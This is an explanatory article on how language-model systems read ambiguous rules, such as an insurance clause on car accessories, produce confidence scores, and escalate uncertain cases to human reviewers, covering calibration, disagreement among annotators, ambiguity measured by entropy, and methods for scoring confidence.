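# Confidence scores, escalation and human review when AI interprets ambiguous rules

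## How an AI system reads a rule, scores its reading and passes cases to people

Confidence-based escalation divides the work of applying written rules between a computer system and human experts. The system, now usually a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language), takes a rule and the facts of a case and produces a *reading*, an answer on how the rule applies to those facts. It also gives a *confidence score*, a number from 0 to 1 meant to be the probability that the reading is correct. The organisation acts on the reading if the score is high enough; otherwise, a human expert decides the case.

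The rule may be a statute, a contract, a benefits regulation or a platform's policy on what users may post. Most cases under such rules are easy, but problems arise with *ambiguous rules*, which competent readers who know the facts apply in different ways. A confident wrong reading of such a rule can cost someone an insurance payment or a month's benefits, and the confidence score is supposed to warn of such errors.

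### A clause on car accessories

One small insurance dispute illustrates most of what can go wrong in this process. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) adapted definitions from a global insurer's consumer materials and wrote short stories around them. They asked native English speakers in the United States whether each policyholder was covered, with "yes", "no" and "can't decide" as the possible answers. In one story, reproduced in *Prompting from the bench* by Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), Steve's car policy includes "Vehicle Damage", defined as loss or damage to the car or to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". A minor accident damages Steve's GPS navigation system while it is in the car, and he files a claim.

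The definition specifies where an accessory has to be but not what counts as one. Steve can point out that people buy navigation devices to use in cars. The insurer can reply that the same device works just as well on a bicycle.

An imaginary claims office receives 1,000 disputes a month under this clause, over items such as navigation devices, dashboard cameras and child seats, and has bought an AI system to help. All figures for the office, here and later, are invented.

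The office's managers probably cannot judge very well whether the clause is ambiguous just by rereading it, because a clause can look clear to each of the people who disagree about it. Waldon and colleagues also asked their participants to guess how many of 100 people would agree with them. On the stories written to be controversial, people overestimated agreement by about 15 percentage points. The researchers misjudged their own stories too. In those they thought plainly outside the cover, only 72% of answers were "no", while 89% were "yes" in those they thought plainly inside it. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, had earlier found the same overestimate of agreement, using scenarios on which courts had reached inconsistent results.

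### Three ways a rule can fail to settle a case

Lawyers and philosophers of language distinguish several ways a text can be unclear. *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction* (Solum, 2010) gives the standard definitions of ambiguity and vagueness. A word is ambiguous in the narrow sense if it has more than one sense, as "cool" can mean chilly or stylish. A word is vague if it has borderline cases. For example, an American man of five feet eleven today is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Solum also describes gaps, where the text does not cover the question.

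The best-known example of a rule with fuzzy edges is a ban on vehicles in a park. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used it in a lecture published in 1958, which Harvard's *Legal Theory* excerpts. Hart argued that the ban plainly covers a car, but questioned whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. He held that every general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retells Lon Fuller's reply, in which patriots want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet many readers would hesitate to ban it. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. Whether or not that holds for every rule, the example shows that searching a text for vague words can miss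 hard cases, since a case can be hard even when the wording is clear.

Gaps, by contrast, come from cases that a rule's drafters did not provide for. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes the philosopher Friedrich Waismann on the word "gold", which people define well enough to tell gold from the metals they know, without noticing the ways in which they have left it undefined. Contracts have the same weakness. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, cite agreements that tied a price to a published list that later stopped appearing, or that hired out a music hall that later burned down.

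The surrounding text of a contract can carry a good deal of evidence about a missing term. Arbel and Hoffman removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Lay readers were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. The parties had agreed on the hidden terms, though, so there was an answer to recover, and the models' accuracy fell to about 60% where the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman think that many terms the parties never wrote can be recovered too. That seems likely for standard terms in standard deals, and much less likely where the parties never had a shared intention.

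Steve's clause can fail in all three ways. "Accessories" on its own might mean belts and handbags, but the word "car" in front of it rules out that sense. It could still mean either equipment fixed to the car or anything made for use with it. Even if the office settles on the wider sense, a telephone in a dashboard holder is a borderline case. If the crash also wipes out a paid map subscription tied to the device, the clause doesn't mention subscriptions, because whoever wrote "in or on the car" was thinking of objects.

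These defects call for different remedies. In Solum's account, context can usually pick out the right sense of an ambiguous word, so giving the system the whole policy instead of one clause may be enough. Context cannot fully settle a vague word, because it doesn't determine where the word's boundary lies. Somebody has to draw that boundary on other grounds, a step Solum calls construction. A gap may also need construction, or a new clause. In practice the defects overlap. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) observe in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Each of those terms is also vague.

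Missing facts are a separate problem from ambiguous wording. If the file does not record whether the device was in the car, two adjusters may disagree only because they guessed differently about where it was. They could resolve that by calling Steve, not by redrafting the clause.

### From claim to decision

The office gives the system the clause, the facts of Steve's claim and anything else it chooses to supply, such as the rest of the policy. The system produces a reading, "covered", and a score, say 0.72. The office has set a *threshold* of 0.80 and passes any case that scores below it to a person, which is called *escalation*. Steve's claim therefore goes to a *reviewer*, here an experienced claims adjuster, who decides it. If the score had been 0.91, the office would have paid Steve without anyone looking at the file.

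*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind for moderating what people post online. A language model gives each case one of four codes: no, yes, inconclusive evidence or inconclusive definition. A second, much simpler statistical model takes signals from that output, including the confidence the language model reports and the probabilities it assigned to the possible codes. This second model is trained on past cases with known answers to estimate the chance that the language model is right, and that estimate is the score. An organisation can test and replace the scoring model without changing the language model.

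The two "inconclusive" codes separate cases with missing facts from cases with unclear rules. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with poor evidence to senior reviewers, and using cases with a poor definition to prompt a change in the guidelines or further training of the model. A manager could not tell from a score of 0.55 alone which response a case needs.

Any such arrangement has four possible outcomes, because a reading may be correct or wrong and the organisation may act on it or escalate it. Suppose that the claims office later goes back over a whole month and finds this:

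| | Reading correct | Reading wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office acted on the reading (score 0.80 or higher) | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Office escalated the case (score below 0.80) | 170 | 130 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 70 wrong readings in the top row went to policyholders without an adjuster seeing them. Adjusters spent time reviewing the 170 readings in the row below that were already correct. A higher threshold might catch some of those 70 errors but would escalate more cases. A lower one would save adjusters' time but let more errors through.

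### What makes a score useful

*Coverage* is the share of cases that an organisation decides without escalation, which in this office is 70%. Higher coverage saves money, but the figure means little without the error rate, which here is 10% (70 wrong readings in 700 decisions).

*Calibration* is how closely confidence scores match results. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the readings scored 0.8 are correct, about 60% of those scored 0.6, and so on. If only 60 out of 100 readings scored 0.8 are correct, the system is overconfident at that level.

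*Ranking ability* is how well the scores place correct readings above wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. It is easy to confuse with calibration, but a system can have either without the other. Suppose two systems each read the office's 1,000 disputes and get 800 right. The first gives every reading a score of 0.80. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for escalation, because any threshold will pass either all the cases to people or none. The second gives 0.99 to every correct reading and 0.95 to every wrong one. A threshold of 0.97 would pass all 200 wrong readings to people and no correct ones. But a manager who took 0.95 at face value would expect 190 of those 200 readings to be right, although all 200 are wrong.

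Human review can also fail through *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. In the office's month, 130 wrong readings reached an adjuster and 70 were never reviewed. If the adjusters corrected all 130, the office finished with 70 errors. If they approved every reading they saw, it finished with 200, the same number as with no reviewers, even though it had paid for 300 reviews.

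### Three settings

The whole workflow is easiest to see in content moderation. Platforms now routinely ask language models to apply terms such as "hate speech" and "incitement", as Gur-Arieh and colleagues report. There are too many posts for people to review them all. According to Bachar and colleagues, the choice between trusting the model and escalating to a person arises billions of times a day.

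Insurance and benefits claims raise the same problem with more money at stake in each case, but there is less public evidence about them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that governments are piloting language-model tools that parse regulations and give people tailored legal guidance. They also describe an Iowa school district that, in 2023, had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its entire catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. For insurance, Waldon and colleagues and Purushothama and colleagues studied how people and models read policy clauses, but not how a working claims desk handles them.

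The third setting is the courts. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, has asked language models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained" and discussed their answers in judicial opinions. Most judicial use of AI is more routine. Researchers at Northwestern University approached a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose. Fewer than a quarter of the sample responded, so keen users may be over-represented. Unlike the claims office, courts have no threshold for passing cases to a person, because a judge decides every case. The outcome therefore depends on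 how critically the judge treats the AI's answer.

### Four questions for the designer

Anyone who builds such a system must first decide by whose standard a reading is correct. The table above has a column for correct readings, which can be filled in only once that standard is chosen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation*, theorists disagree about whether legal interpretation seeks the linguistic meaning of the text, the best resolution of the dispute, or what the provision contributes to the law. The claims office could ask how most policyholders would understand "accessories", how a court would rule, or what its own senior adjuster thinks, and the answers can differ. Under a doctrine called *contra proferentem*, courts prefer the reading of an unclear contract term that favours the party who did not draft it, so Steve might win in court even if most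 readers would have rejected his claim.

The next step is to score confidence in the reading. A language model will readily produce a score when prompted, but the score is useful only if it tracks how often the model's readings are correct by the chosen standard.

How confident the system should be depends on the consequences of a mistake. A threshold of 0.80 may be reasonable for a damaged navigation device, where a wrong refusal costs Steve the price of the device and can be corrected through a complaint. With the same threshold for a disability benefit, a wrong refusal could leave a household without income while it appeals.

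Escalation protects Steve only if the adjuster reads the clause, considers the facts and is prepared to overrule the system. A signed file doesn't show whether any of this happened, so the office needs another way to find out.

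## Deciding what counts as a correct reading

The claims office has to choose a standard of correctness before it can check the 0.72 score its system gave the reading "covered". The standard could be an authority's ruling, the majority view among experts, the full spread of experts' answers, or the best reading of the clause regardless of what anyone says about it.

### Four standards

The office could treat a ruling by an authority, such as a court, an ombudsman or its own senior adjuster, as the correct reading, because that ruling settles whether Steve gets his money. The score would then be a forecast that the office could compare with rulings as they come in. However, few disputes over a navigation device reach a court, and courts do not always read rules as other people do. In 1993 the US Supreme Court considered a statute that lengthens the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in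 relation to a drug trafficking offence. It held by six votes to three that a drug dealer's offer to trade a gun for cocaine counted. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, put the same facts to law students, who largely agreed that ordinary readers would side with the defendant. A system that predicts the Court's rulings well could therefore still be wrong about how ordinary readers would interpret a rule.

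Where nobody has ruled, the office can ask several experts and adopt the most common answer, known as the *majority label*. This reduces the effect of one expert's mistake. But a vote of 6 to 4 produces the same label as a vote of 10 to 0, and the office has to decide whose votes count. *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that judges should take account of other judges' votes only when those judges share relevant parts of their interpretive framework. Similarly, if some adjusters ask what the words mean and others ask what a court would do, the office is combining answers to two different questions.

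The *reader distribution* is the share of competent readers who would give each possible answer. If 30% of adjusters would refuse Steve's claim and the office assigns files at random, his chance of refusal is about 30%, which the majority label hides. The lexicographer Bryan Garner argues in *Ambiguity in Law* that disagreement alone does not establish ambiguity, and some of the dissenters may be careless or mistaken. The distribution is also expensive to collect, and the office still needs a further rule for turning a split vote into a decision to pay or refuse.

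Lawyers often argue as though a text has a right answer that courts, experts and the public can all miss. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended that view even for hard cases. Brett Kavanaugh, then a federal appeals judge, took a related position in a lecture published by the Heritage Foundation (2018). He said that no definitive guide exists for telling clear statutes from ambiguous ones, and that judges should instead "decide on the best reading of the statute". Under this standard, a lone adjuster who notices words that nine colleagues overlooked can be right. But to test a confidence score, the office needs an answer to compare it with, and it can get one only from a person or a panel, so in practice it relies on an authority or a vote.

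The office can follow an authority where one has ruled on the point, and record how readers' answers are distributed where none has. Each adjuster should look for the best reading when answering.

### One claim, two scores

Suppose that the office asks ten experienced adjusters about Steve's claim, separately, and seven say "covered". Suppose also that a rival system gives the reading "covered" a score of 0.95, where the office's own system gave it 0.72. A single case cannot prove a probability wrong, but it can show which score comes closer:

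| Standard | Answer in Steve's case | Score of 0.95 for "covered" | Score of 0.72 for "covered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, if the senior adjuster refuses the claim | "Not covered" | Very far off | Far off, but less so |
| Majority label | "Covered" | Close to the ideal of 1.00 | Too cautious |
| Reader distribution | 70% "covered", 30% "not covered" | Too high by 0.25 | Too high by 0.02 |
| Best reading | Whatever the best argument supports | Depends on who judges the argument | Depends on who judges the argument |

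Under the reader distribution, the score becomes the probability that a randomly chosen competent reader would agree with the system.

Ten adjusters give only a rough estimate of that probability. If the whole profession were evenly divided, at least seven of ten randomly chosen adjusters would still say "covered" about 17% of the time.

### Why a majority label distorts calibration

The usual test of calibration assumes that every case has one right answer. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that the test fails when that answer is a majority label and people genuinely disagree. Suppose adjusters divide 7 to 3 in favour of "covered" on each of 100 disputes, and a system reflects this split by giving "covered" a score of 0.70 every time. Its answer matches the majority label in all 100 cases, so its accuracy is 100%, its average score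 is 0.70 and its calibration error is 30 percentage points. The system could pass the test only by reporting 1.00 every time, which would hide the disagreement among adjusters.

Baan and colleagues showed the effect on about 1,500 pairs of English sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence scores and accuracy across groups of answers with similar scores, where 0 is ideal. A hypothetical system that reproduced people's votes exactly had an error of 0.25. The language model RoBERTa had a lower error of 0.14, although it matched the majority on only 74% of the pairs.

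They propose comparing the system's probabilities with people's votes case by case. One measure tests whether the system ranks the possible answers in the same order as people do, and another compares how evenly the probabilities and the votes are spread across the answers. The strictest is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences between the system's probabilities and the shares of the vote. In Steve's case, the rival system gives 0.95 to "covered" and 0.05 to "not covered". Each figure differs from the adjusters' vote by 0.25, so the distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. The distance for the office's own system is 0.02, although both systems rank the answers in the same order as the adjusters. The choice of measure can change how well a system appears to perform. A standard correction cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced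 its average distance from people's votes only from 0.26 to 0.22.

Majority labels can still be useful. The office might reasonably want to know how likely it is that most adjusters would say "covered", and a system could be well calibrated on that question. But that probability may be close to 1 while the share of adjusters who would say "covered" is 0.70, so one score cannot report both.

### What the dissenters add

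Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that disagreement between the people labelling a test set is information, although researchers who build test sets have usually treated it as noise to remove. Plank separates errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation, which arises when a case is hard or more than one answer is reasonable. One study Plank cites found such variation in at least 20% of its data. Plank urges researchers to release each person's answer instead of only the majority's, with as much background as possible, and reports that written reasons for the answers have also been useful.

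Telling error from variation remains difficult, as Plank acknowledges, and the adjusters' reasons would help the office do it. One of the three dissenting adjusters may have missed the line in the file showing that the device was in the car. The office should correct that answer before counting it. Another may think that a device that works just as well on a bicycle is not a *car* accessory, and other adjusters will probably think so too.

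Discarding the dissent can also make an AI system look too good in comparison with human adjusters. This happens when an office tests the system against the majority and its adjusters against each other, which gives the system the easier test. Two adjusters drawn at random from the ten agree only 53% of the time (in 24 of the 45 possible pairs). Agreement rises to 70% when each adjuster is compared with the majority of the other nine, because a majority varies less than one person's reading.

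*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this in software engineering, where researchers use language models to grade things such as programmers' notes on changes to code. GPT-4 rated how well the notes explained the reason for a change. On the notes that people disagreed about most, its agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while people's agreement with one another was only 0.40. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the others, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap with GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

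The way the researchers picked the disputed items also distorted the results. Choosing items because certain people disagreed on them is bound to make those people look inconsistent. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43, but a person put in the model's place also led, by 0.39 to 0.48. Across whole benchmarks, the best models from the original studies scored below comparable human raters, and three newer ones, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement. The arithmetic behind the effect applies to any vote, but these were not legal texts, so its size may differ for insurance claims.

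### Preferences colour what looks clear

Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, give reason to distrust one adjuster's opinion on whether the clause is ambiguous, though it is easier to get than ten answers. They point out that people who call a text ambiguous may mean that they themselves are uncertain, or that ordinary readers would disagree about it. They put both versions of the question to nearly 1,000 law students. According to the abstract, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*, answers about the students' own view were "strongly biased by their policy preferences", while answers about ordinary readers were not. Samaha (2018), in *Lexical Ordering in Statutory Interpretation*, reports that students with strong preferences were less likely to find the criminal statutes ambiguous.

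In their 2011 study, Farnsworth and colleagues asked more than 1,500 law students to judge meaning instead of ambiguity, and told them to set their policy preferences aside. One case turned on whether a seller of child pornography had to know that the performer was a minor. Among students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85% thought that the government's reading fitted the statute's ordinary meaning better, compared with 11% of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. When the question was which reading *ordinary readers* would prefer, the figures were 37% and 40%, so the gap almost vanished. In other cases, changing the question reduced the influence of preferences without removing it. Asking students to predict how courts would rule did not remove the bias either, since they tended to predict the rulings they wanted.

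Experienced professionals may be better at ignoring legally irrelevant details. Samaha reports an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which participants judged whether leaving water dispensers at the US–Mexico border was littering. The dispensers were left either by people helping immigrants or by workers building a border fence. This difference influenced law students and the public, but judges and lawyers tended to find no violation in either version. Claims adjusters may have some of the same professional discipline, but they work for the company that pays the claims.

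Asking adjusters what other people would say is therefore better than asking whether the clause seems clear to them. But people also overestimate how many others share their reading, as the survey that included Steve's story showed. The safest method is to have several adjusters decide the case separately and count their answers.

### Measuring how ambiguous a rule is

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, turn such a count into a measure of ambiguity. They start from a set of "reasonable interpreters". A way of interpreting a rule is reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical justification and reaches its answers by coherent reasoning. Each interpreter decides whether the facts of a case comply with the rule. The researchers then calculate the *entropy* of the answers, a standard measure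 of how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of interpreters who give a particular answer, and the sum runs over all the answers given. With two possible answers, entropy runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when they divide equally. For the ten adjusters in Steve's case:

- 7 to 3: H = −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88
- 10 to 0: H = −(1 × log₂ 1) = 0

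Even one dissenter among ten produces an entropy of 0.47. A 7 to 3 split has the same entropy whether it goes for or against Steve, so entropy shows how contested a case is but not which reading to adopt. The average entropy over many cases measures how ambiguous the rule is. Steve's clause might have a low average if most of the office's disputes were over child seats and every adjuster paid for those.

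He, Nadeem and colleagues applied the measure to rules for chatbots, with language models as the interpreters instead of people. They adapted 56 rules from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, and took real conversations between people and chatbots as the cases. Five models judged the same responses with no guidance on how to read the rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half the cases. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in over 85% of cases.

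### Constraining the readers or rewriting the rule

One remedy is to leave the rule unchanged and tell every interpreter to read it the same way. The researchers wrote 12 instructions modelled on theories of statutory interpretation and on canons, which are lawyers' rules of thumb for reading texts. One instruction, for example, called for a narrow reading and another for a broad one. They tested these on the five rules the models had disagreed about most, using 5,000 conversations. For all five, entropy was at or near its highest without an instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

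A smaller set of permitted methods can produce more entropy than the full set, although He, Nadeem and colleagues also argue that it never can. If the office kept only six of its ten adjusters, three from each side, entropy would rise from 0.88 to 1. An instruction has to make readers agree more, and only a trial will show whether it does. It may also have less effect on people than on models. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, describes a longstanding question about whether judges who cite canons are sincerely looking for ordinary meaning or justifying an outcome they already prefer.

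The other remedy is to change the wording. Here the researchers made 12 interpreters from a single model by instructing it in the 12 ways. They again chose the five rules that caused the most disagreement. A second, smaller model proposed ten rewordings at a time. The researchers kept the version with the lowest average entropy on a set of contested cases and repeated the process until the gains were negligible. They also trained the smaller model by trial and error, rewarding it for agreement among the interpreters and for staying close to the original text.

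On 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting, the original rules had average entropies between 0.27 and 0.41, while the best rewordings had average entropies between 0.02 and 0.10. For instance, changing a duty to "minimize overall threats to humanity" to a duty to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered the rule's entropy from 0.41 to 0.03.

Rewording a rule to get this kind of agreement can change its meaning. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, while its replacement only forbids responses that "promote or condone" them. A neutral account of the history of torture satisfies the new rule but arguably breaks the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the selected rewordings with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but approval from such a small panel gives a rule's author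 little protection. The researchers caution that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

The claims office would face the same choice. It could define car accessories to include "portable devices made for use in a vehicle", or limit them to "equipment permanently fitted to the car". Either wording would probably lead all ten adjusters to agree on a claim like Steve's, but with opposite results for the policyholder. The insurer can't use entropy to choose between them, because the choice depends on what cover it means to sell and at what price.

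A person should still decide Steve's claim, because a new clause would not apply to it. But if dozens of the 300 cases the office escalates each month raise the same question about portable devices, its adjusters will keep answering it one file at a time, and not always in the same way. The insurer could end most of those disputes by rewording the clause in future policies. A benefits office cannot amend a statute, but it may be able to issue guidance with a similar effect.

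Some vagueness is worth keeping. He, Nadeem and colleagues note that legislators use open wording to reach agreement and to leave room for circumstances they cannot foresee, and a general word like "accessories" can cover devices invented after the clause was written. Escalation suits the unforeseen cases that such wording leaves open. When the same disagreement recurs and the rule's owner knows which answer it wants, rewriting the rule is better.

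## Getting a confidence score for a reading

A confidence score can come from probabilities inside the language model, from a number the model writes, from repeated runs, or from a second model that has learned to predict the first one's mistakes. Suppose the claims office tries all four on Steve's claim. The reading is "covered" every time, but the scores differ:

| Method | What the office needs | Extra cost per case | Score for "covered" |
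|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | A model that reveals its probabilities | Almost none | 0.88 |
| Stated confidence | Any model | A few more words of output | 0.90 |
| Agreement across 20 runs | Any model | 19 more runs | 0.85 |
| Second model | Hundreds of past cases with known answers | One run of a small model | 0.72 |

The office chose the second model, which produced the score of 0.72. With any of the other methods, Steve's claim would have cleared the 0.80 threshold and no adjuster would have seen it.

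### The probability of the answer word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The office tells the model to answer with a single digit, 1 for "covered" or 0 for "not covered", and looks up the probabilities for that step. Say the model gives 0.79 to "1", 0.11 to "0" and the remaining 0.10 to tokens that are not valid answers. The office leaves out the invalid tokens, so the confidence score for "covered" is 0.79 ÷ (0.79 + 0.11) = 0.88.

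The model computes these figures anyway, so they take almost no extra computation. However, *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) points out that many companies that sell access to closed models do not release the figures.

The figure measures how strongly the preceding text, including anything the model has just written, points to one answer. If the model first argues that a navigation device is a car accessory, "covered" becomes almost certain to follow, however weak the argument. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) reports this problem in a study of more than 193,000 moderation decisions at Reddit, where confidence at the final answer stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 even when the classification reversed.

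They also took probabilities from earlier in the text. An audit model received a post, the rules and a proposed decision. It cited a rule, answered whether the opposite decision was also justifiable, and then rated the proposed decision as clearly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible. The score combined the probabilities at the last two steps. Its calibration error was low, at about 0.05, but the score predicted the audit model's own rating, which could be wrong. In a small but encouraging check against human judgment, the scores correlated at 0.66 with the ratings of 121 people over 30 cases.

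### A confidence the model writes down

The office can also ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 and divide it by 100. This works with any model that produces text, but the model does not always give a usable number. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, could extract one from only 39 of 50 answers to science questions. The office therefore needs a rule for missing scores, and the safe rule is to escalate.

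The model produces the "90" in the same way as the rest of its text, as a likely continuation of what came before. That process doesn't require counting how often its readings of similar clauses were correct. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express certainty, but not how often such statements prove correct.

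A model's stated confidence may reflect more than its token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered and blocked signals inside language models to trace where a stated confidence comes from. They found that a model evaluates its answer while producing it, stores that evaluation just after the answer, and retrieves it when prompted for a number. The stored evaluation also contained information that the token probabilities did not.

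Still, an internal evaluation can be badly wrong. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, predicted the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when it gave only a weak hint that the die was weighted, although the predictions were about equally far off in both conditions.

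### Agreement between repeated answers

Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The office runs Steve's claim 20 times, gets "covered" 17 times, and uses 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85 as the score. Some systems vary this method by prompting the model to imitate several human annotators.

Repeating the question shows how stable the model's answer is. Suppose the model answers "covered" with probability *q* on any one run. As the office adds runs, the share of "covered" answers approaches *q*, with a typical error of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*) after *n* runs. For *q* = 0.85 and 20 runs, that is about 0.08. More runs would measure *q* more precisely but add no information about the clause. If the model has learned the wrong meaning for "accessories" as insurers use the word, that error will affect every run.

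Ding measured how often this happens, using results from 53 people on a graduate computing course who asked models each exam question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 (2025) gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the results, and 48% of those stable answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Asking models from several companies may not solve this, because Ding found signs that GPT and Claude models shared some of their wrong answers. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors based on consistency did worse than chance on errors that a model kept repeating.

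Rewording the question is a harder test than repeating it, because it can expose an answer that depends on an irrelevant detail. Suppose 17 of 20 runs say "covered" when that option comes first in the prompt, but only 9 of 20 when it comes second. Much of the 0.85 score then came from the order. Ding found that the order of the options also accounted for part of the agreement on the science questions. The office has to keep the facts legally the same when it rewords the question, because changing "navigation system" to "telephone" would create a different case.

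Reversing the question is another useful check. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. They combine the answers as

x = (q + (1 − q′)) / 2

where q is 1 for "yes, it permits this" and q′ is 1 for "yes, it prohibits this". Consistent answers give 1 or 0, while two yeses or two noes give 0.5. Their example is a rule that students cannot use AI for homework, applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself. The rule does not clearly permit or prohibit that. They developed the measure for policies, with people as well as simulated readers giving the answers. For Steve's claim, the office could ask whether the clause covers the device and then whether it leaves the device out.

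O'Herlihy and Català also tested repetition on rules. They audited 100 contested moderation decisions 1,000 times each, with randomness set low. Half the decisions were chosen because earlier audits had been unstable. In 44 of the 100, between 10% and 90% of the audits rated the decision indefensible, so a single audit's result was partly luck. They attribute the instability mainly to ambiguous rules, because the gap in variation between unstable and stable cases barely changed when they raised the randomness tenfold. That rules out simple sampling noise, but the audit model may still have just been bad at those cases.

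### A second model that predicts mistakes

None of these signals shows on its own how often it has been right. Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the media company Zefr, address this in their content-moderation system with a scoring model that learns which combinations of signals went with correct answers.

The language model in that system gives its answer code as a single digit, with 2 for inconclusive evidence and 3 for inconclusive definition. The researchers then collect several families of signals, which they call performance predictors:

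- **Answer probabilities:** these include the probability of the top answer, its lead over the runner-up, and the entropy of the whole set.
- **Stated confidence:** the model gives a number from 0 to 100 and a band from "very low" to "very high".
- **Reasons for uncertainty:** two yes-or-no signals record whether the model chose code 2 or code 3.
- **Written reasoning:** the researchers measured how predictable each token was when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

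They left the last family out of their results because written reasoning inflated the model's confidence and harmed calibration. But Ding found that on science questions, reasoning reduced the share of wrong answers among GPT-4.1 mini's stable ones from 39% to 28%. The two findings are compatible because Ding compared whole runs, each with its own reasoning, whereas a token probability at the end of a single run comes after the model has written reasoning for one side.

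The second model, or *meta-model*, is a ridge regression. It multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results:

s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

Here the f's are the signals, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Training picks the weights that bring s closest to 1 for past cases the language model got right and to 0 for those it got wrong. It also adds a penalty for large weights, λ(w₁² + w₂² + …). Signals such as entropy and the top probability overlap, and without the penalty the regression could give them large weights that nearly cancel out. A final step converts s into a probability.

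For Steve's claim, the signals might be a top probability of 0.88, a lead of 0.76, a stated confidence of 90 and no inconclusive code. The meta-model can still return 0.72, lower than the score from any other method, if only about 72% of past readings with similar signals were correct.

Bachar and colleagues tested the method on two sets of content. They put the policy definitions in the prompt, so the model had to apply stated rules. The first set was 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and the second was 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and children's content. They measured ranking ability by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

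On the texts, the meta-model ranked answers better than the best single probability signal did for all seven language models tested. The gain was large for GPT-4o mini (from 0.84 to 0.93) but negligible for GPT-4o. On the videos, ranking improved for three of nine models and got worse for the other six, in some cases only slightly. The video test set contained only 45 errors, so the small differences may be due to chance.

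The cost results look more impressive. Bachar and colleagues priced a human review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error. For GPT-4o mini on the texts, they report these costs:

| Policy | Cases escalated | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | $127 |
| Escalate on the top answer's probability | 339 | $138 |
| Escalate on the meta-model's score | 148 | $38 |

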